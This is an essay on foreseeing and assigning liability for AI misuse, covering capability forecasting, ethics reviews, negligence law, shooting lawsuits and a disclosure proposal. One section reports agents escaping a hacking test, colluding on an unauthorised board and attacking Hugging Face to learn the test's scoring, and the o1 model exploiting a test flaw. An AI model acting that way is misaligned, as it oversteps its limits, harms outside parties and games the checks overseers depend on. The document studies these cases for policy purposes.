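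*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many tasks on which smaller models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing small models gives no warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues in response that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the tests.

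Suppose that an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, that it fails if any step fails, and that the steps are independent. A model's success then depends on how reliable it is at each one:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A developer that scores only complete attacks sees almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise. It could have avoided being surprised by the rise if it had also scored each step of the attacks, which would have shown steady improvement.

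For misuse, though, the steep rise is real however it is scored, because a criminal gains little from completing nine-tenths of an attack. The practical answer to the argument over whether emergence is a mirage is therefore to measure a model's performance on each step to predict its performance on the whole attack. This works only if the developer knows the steps, and a model may also find a route with fewer of them.

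More recent research is only partly encouraging. Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. In some cases they could make this prediction for models with up to four times the compute, which may be less than the gap between one frontier model and the next. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

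### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A developer can correctly forecast a model's ability and still be unprepared for what the model does with it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

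Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse. OpenAI failed to foresee the agents' conduct rather than their capability, since it already treated its models as highly capable at hacking. Broadly, it had assumed that the test environment would contain the agents, that they would work separately and stick to their assigned targets, and that its staff would soon notice if they didn't. All four assumptions were wrong, and OpenAI lost about a week because of the last one.

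OpenAI had some reason to doubt them. Its 2024 safety report on the o1 model described a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test system's set-up and used it to get the answer another way. OpenAI treated this as a harmless example of a model pursuing its goal in an unexpected way. Nobody could have predicted the message board from this incident, but a careful developer might have concluded that a much more capable model would also look for weaknesses in the test itself.

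Much of the law on misuse would not have required anyone to consider what a model might do when nobody hostile is using it. A developer can conscientiously list hostile people and what each might do with a model, as the American draft guidelines recommend, without considering that risk. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a separate risk. An ordinary hacking test is relevant to both misuse and loss of control, because it measures whether a model could help a criminal by letting the model attempt the hacking itself.

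### Does compulsory reflection improve foresight?

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The following year it replaced the requirement with a checklist, encouraged authors to discuss possible harms, and had ethics reviewers read some of the papers.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed 231 statements written under the later rules. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) concludes from this and other research that computer scientists may mention possible harms but rarely discuss or carry out ways to reduce them, and that many believe the harms will happen whatever they do. Computer scientists also concentrate on harm from technical errors. This focus would not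 have helped the drug researchers, because their software could propose poisons while working correctly.

The requirement itself may be partly to blame. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected all the 2020 NeurIPS broader impact statements and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. A researcher who has finished a paper can do little about its consequences except describe them, and describing candidly how people could misuse the work might only make it harder to publish.

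Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires applicants to participating grant programmes to describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel from several disciplines then questions the plan, and the university releases no money until the process is complete. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues evaluated the review's first year in their 2021 paper *Ethics and society review*. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often.

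These results are more promising than those from NeurIPS, and the differences between the two schemes probably explain some of the gap. At Stanford, outsiders question the researchers, as the Swiss laboratory did with the drug researchers, and do so while the project can still change. But few people responded, so the true share who felt an influence could plausibly be from 37 to 77 per cent. Respondents were also judging their own conduct, and some may have wanted to please a body that controls access to funding. Neither the NeurIPS studies nor the Stanford one compared the harms people predicted with what happened later, so they cannot show that anyone's foresight became more accurate.

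Katzman and his co-authors would reply that accuracy is the wrong measure, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it has succeeded even though its forecast turns out false. They would judge the team by whom it consulted, how it looked for harms and what it did about them. This is sensible for harms within the team's control, though it makes it easier for a team to pass off a well-documented formality as foresight. A developer's prediction of when its rivals' models will reach a given level of hacking ability, by contrast, has little effect on the result, so anyone can check its accuracy afterwards.

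A funding body could test compulsory reflection more directly by randomly assigning half of its successful applicants to a Stanford-style review and asking all of them to list the main ways someone might misuse their work. A panel that didn't know who had been through the review could compare the lists with its own and, five years later, with what people had actually done with the research.

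## Who should answer for misuse that could have been foreseen?

When someone misuses an AI model to do harm, the victims may sue its developer even if no statute required the developer to anticipate the misuse. American courts mostly decide such cases under negligence law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But a developer that can pay for the harm is not always best able to prevent it, and governments may be better at some kinds of prevention.

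### A warning in the test results

Suppose a company in Austin is about to release a model that writes software. In March, a tester reports that the model can write a program to disable the pumps at a small waterworks, and that the company's filters miss about a third of disguised requests for such a program. Better filters would take six weeks and cost $3 million. The executives release the model on time. In August, an extortionist uses it to shut down a Kansas town's pumps. The shutdown bursts pipes under half the streets, and the town sues for $60 million.

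The town must first show that the company owed it a duty, which is usually easy when the company's own activity created the risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Courts are more reluctant to require anyone to control a stranger. If the town complained only that the company had read the extortionist's messages and not called the police, the town would generally have to show a special relationship, such as the one the California Supreme Court found between a therapist and a dangerous patient in *Tarasoff* (1976).

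The next element is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If better filters would have cut the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, they would have prevented expected harm of $4.8 million (8 per cent of $60 million). That is more than the filters' cost, so leaving them out was careless. If they would have cut the chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, they would have prevented only $2.4 million, and the release might have been reasonable. Juries rarely calculate like this, and the tester's memo would probably influence them more than any percentage.

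The town must also prove causation, meaning that the carelessness made a difference. If the extortionist had attacked two other towns before the model existed, better filters might not have stopped him. His conversation logs could settle this, but only if the town learns that he used a model.

Finally, the company will argue that the extortionist's crime broke the chain of causation between its release of the model and the damage. Under the modern trend that van der Merwe and his co-authors describe, a third party's misuse breaks the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Here the tester had predicted the misuse in writing. The company would have a much better defence if the extortionist had used the model only to edit a ransom note and had then damaged the pumps with a hammer, because the tester's warning would have had little to do with that harm.

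Courts do not apply the foreseeability test uniformly, and van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Some courts have protected gun makers from liability for shootings that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such suits were socially undesirable or too hard to administer. States may disagree about the liability of AI developers as much as they have about that of gun makers.

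### What courts have decided so far

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes complaints alleging that a safety team recommended telling the police but company leaders overruled it. OpenAI banned the account, and the user opened another. The company disputes parts of this version of events, including who took part in the decision. Newsday reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

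British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, after dozens of suits by victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim for "not just foreseeable but known harm". The province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the police and that it designed an unsafe product. The first claim is difficult because courts are reluctant to make anyone responsible for controlling a stranger, while the second concerns OpenAI's own activity. OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss the victims' suits, and its lawyers say any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

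In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

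Several rulings bear on these arguments, though none decides whether a developer is liable for a user's crime. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide go ahead. She treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury considered what the company should have foreseen.

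In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. It held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers, and that knowing some dealers broke the law was not enough. The Court was applying a federal gun statute, but the ruling suggests that plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that OpenAI aided a shooting than that it was careless.

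On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The mother's estate was already suing in state court, and Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg let both cases continue. The decision was procedural, but according to the Daily Journal, Seeborg explained that a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about. A developer that knows its chatbot endangers unstable users may not know that it also endangers their families.

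A federal judge has also ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs on 8 December 2026, with some redactions. OpenAI had spent months trying to keep them confidential, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Other developers will have noticed that their own files could become public evidence.

### The incentive not to look

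The Austin company would have a stronger defense if nobody had tested its model on waterworks, because the town would then have no memo to show the jury. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating risks or writing them down.

Publishing rules carries a similar risk, because it can give a plaintiff more to quote. British Columbia's complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". It also cites the company's privacy policy, which allowed but did not require OpenAI to give users' data to the authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

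But ignorance is a weaker defence than it seems, because courts ask what a careful developer would have known. The town could call experts to testify that other companies routinely run such tests. Courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, though following them does not guarantee a win. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, even though tugs commonly lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. They argue from this case that voluntary guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, may already carry legal weight.

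Proving what a company should have found is harder than proving what it did find, so companies have some incentive not to test for misuse. A legislature can reduce that incentive by requiring the tests, as the EU and some American states partly do, or by making them count as evidence of care. American courts generally bar plaintiffs from proving negligence by pointing to safety improvements a defendant made after an injury, but this rule would not protect a memo in which a tester described the danger before an attack. Protecting such memos completely would go too far, because a company could then write down a danger, ignore it and keep the memo from the jury. It would be better to credit the company for running the test and still hold it responsible for what it did with the result.

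### Liability without fault

Strict liability would remove most of a developer's incentive not to look for dangers, because it would pay for the harm whether or not it had looked, and so would gain by finding dangers early. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Frontier AI might qualify, but courts rarely add new activities, and they usually decline to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. The objection about control is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers.

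The EU has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and a maker must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. The maker remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act both contribute to an injury. But victims must still show a defect, and only individuals can claim, so a European town would need another legal basis. The EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025.

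Neither form of liability works well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $2 billion could remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster by spending $100 million. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it is better off taking the risk.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits what the industry pays but not the damage an accident can do. Insurers would also struggle to price coverage for an AI catastrophe, since none has ever happened.

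Liability also relies on each company's own estimate of its risk. If ten companies train equally dangerous models, the first to release may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Partly for this reason, van der Merwe and his co-authors want regulation to be the main safeguard, with lawsuits as a supplement.

### Developers or governments?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. That favours making developers responsible, because the Austin company could have greatly reduced the risk for $3 million, while protecting every small waterworks in the country would cost far more. Kierans and colleagues agree and want AI companies to remain responsible for harm even when others misuse their systems. They point out that nuclear operators are liable for what third parties do if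 the operators' security was inadequate.

Large AI companies cite their expertise as a reason to let them regulate themselves, according to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That expertise is also a reason to hold them liable when their measures fail.

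The case for holding governments responsible is that they have information and powers that developers lack. A developer can read a user's conversation but can't visit the user's home, and it doesn't know which groups an intelligence agency is watching. Governments can also arrest people and protect the likely targets. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come fairly close to this position in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Private companies such as email providers, rather than the state, would be responsible for some of those defences.

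Tumbler Ridge shows why neither can easily do the job alone. Canadian police could have investigated the user, but OpenAI had the messages and gave them to the police only after the shooting. Referring every worrying conversation to the police would not work well either. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each dangerous one. Human reviewers could clear most of them. According to the complaints, OpenAI's reviewers had already judged the Tumbler Ridge user's account a credible risk, and the dispute is about the higher threshold the company's leaders then applied.

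### A system for reporting dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed dividing the work in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on a practice from cybersecurity, in which a person who finds a software flaw privately tells those who can fix it before announcing it. The system would work roughly like this:

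1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous capability. The finder may be the developer, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a single coordinator, preferably inside the U.S. government. Congress would make reporting compulsory for developers of the relevant models and set deadlines.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. For attacks on infrastructure, this would be the cybersecurity agency CISA.
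4. The agency verifies the finding and brings in other defenders, such as cloud computing providers or companies that make DNA to order.
5. The defenders respond before the capability becomes public. The developer adds safeguards and protects the model from theft, and agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses.

In the institute's hypothetical example, officials and a developer spend a year repairing infrastructure using a model that is unusually good at hacking. When a hostile state then builds a similar model, its attacks achieve little. Reporting a dangerous capability can therefore help put it to good use. The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

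Under this system, the Austin tester's finding could have reached CISA five months before the attack. But companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, and even confirming a capability might be a crime, for instance if a model can work out classified nuclear information. The institute also found that experts considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. With vague definitions, companies afraid of liability might report everything, which would make the important cases harder to find.

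The institute published its proposal before President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers to file some reports. A new reporting law would also have to specify what happens if officials do nothing. The federal government is largely immune from suits over its policy judgements, so the Kansas town might have nobody to sue if reporting a danger released the developer from its duty of care.

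### Hard cases

Suppose a company in Toronto publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist strips out the safeguards at little expense, and a criminal uses the altered copy. By then the company can do nothing about it. Its easiest chance to prevent the harm came just before publication, when it could have tested the model without safeguards and withheld it if the results were alarming. Since people often strip safeguards, a court could well find the hobbyist's act foreseeable. The company would have a better defence if the hobbyist had added the dangerous ability himself, for example by training the model on data about pathogens. In either case, victims would struggle to prove what happened, because the company has no logs of what a downloaded copy does.

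A government can't recall the copies either, though it can still protect the targets. Reports therefore help most before publication, or while a tool is still improving. In the institute's second example, officials track the progress of an open-source program for designing biological agents and gradually prepare countermeasures.

Negligence law makes little allowance for inexperience or lack of money, so a start-up with five employees owes the people it endangers reasonable care, just as Google does. But small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they lacked the resources for full risk assessments. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

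Academics also lack support. In SIPRI's example, a researcher who publishes an algorithm for controlling drone swarms makes it available to both armies and criminals. Many large universities have boards that could advise on this, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior researchers often don't. Science courses seldom teach how to assess misuse, and careful assessment does little for a researcher's career. These findings come from workshops and roundtables rather than a representative survey, but they suggest that a duty to foresee misuse would lead to many poor assessments if it came without practical help. SIPRI recommends that governments build national testing facilities and provide resources for small companies. A reporting system could also offer to test these developers' work before release.

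The third hard case is a government that wants the dangerous capability for itself. Boulanin and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. If a developer reported that its model had found a flaw in software used by both American hospitals and a foreign navy, CISA would want to repair it, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it. The National Security Agency once kept such a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017 and was then used in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

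The institute says its coordinator should be impartial, but that may be difficult inside a government that is also a customer. Suing the developer may not help either, because American contractors can escape some liability for equipment they build to the government's specifications. To use this defence, a contractor must have warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. This gives contractors a reason to report dangers, but it also protects them when the government ignores the report.

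### Objections to the duty

Some object that any such duty favours large companies. A proper assessment costing $2 million would take 0.02 per cent of annual revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 40 per cent from one earning $5 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the American state laws largely do, but this also exempts small developers of specialised and dangerous tools. Public testing seems a better solution, since the duty could then depend on what a model can do rather than on who can afford to examine it. Having no duty also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because careless rivals can release sooner and spend less.

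Researchers may object that the duty limits what they can publish, and so what others can check and build on. SIPRI replies that they can choose something between full openness and secrecy. They can leave out the dangerous details, as the drug researchers who found toxic molecules did, or release a less capable version. Still, outsiders can't fully check a result that depends on the missing details. AI companies also cite the danger of helping attackers when they decline to publish their safety methods, and critics then have a harder time telling whether those methods work.

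The remaining objection is that the duty gives more weight to speculative harms than to lost benefits. The Kansas town can sue over its burst pipes, but nobody can sue a company for withholding, out of caution, a model that would have helped waterworks repair their software. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore be too careful.

In principle, negligence law can take this into account, because the cost of a precaution includes the value of the good uses it prevents. If the Austin company's filters would also have blocked 100,000 useful requests worth $30 each, their total cost would have been $6 million instead of $3 million. That is more than the $4.8 million of harm they would have prevented, so the release might have been reasonable. The company would have to persuade a jury of this after the pipes had burst, so it would be wise to estimate the benefits in March and keep a record.

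Strict liability gives developers no such defence. Suppose a model does $10 billion of good and $2 billion of harm, and its developer earns $1 billion from it. Society would gain a net $8 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release the model. A legislature that wanted strict liability could limit it to the gravest harms, such as mass casualties, where a developer's mistake would be hardest to repair.
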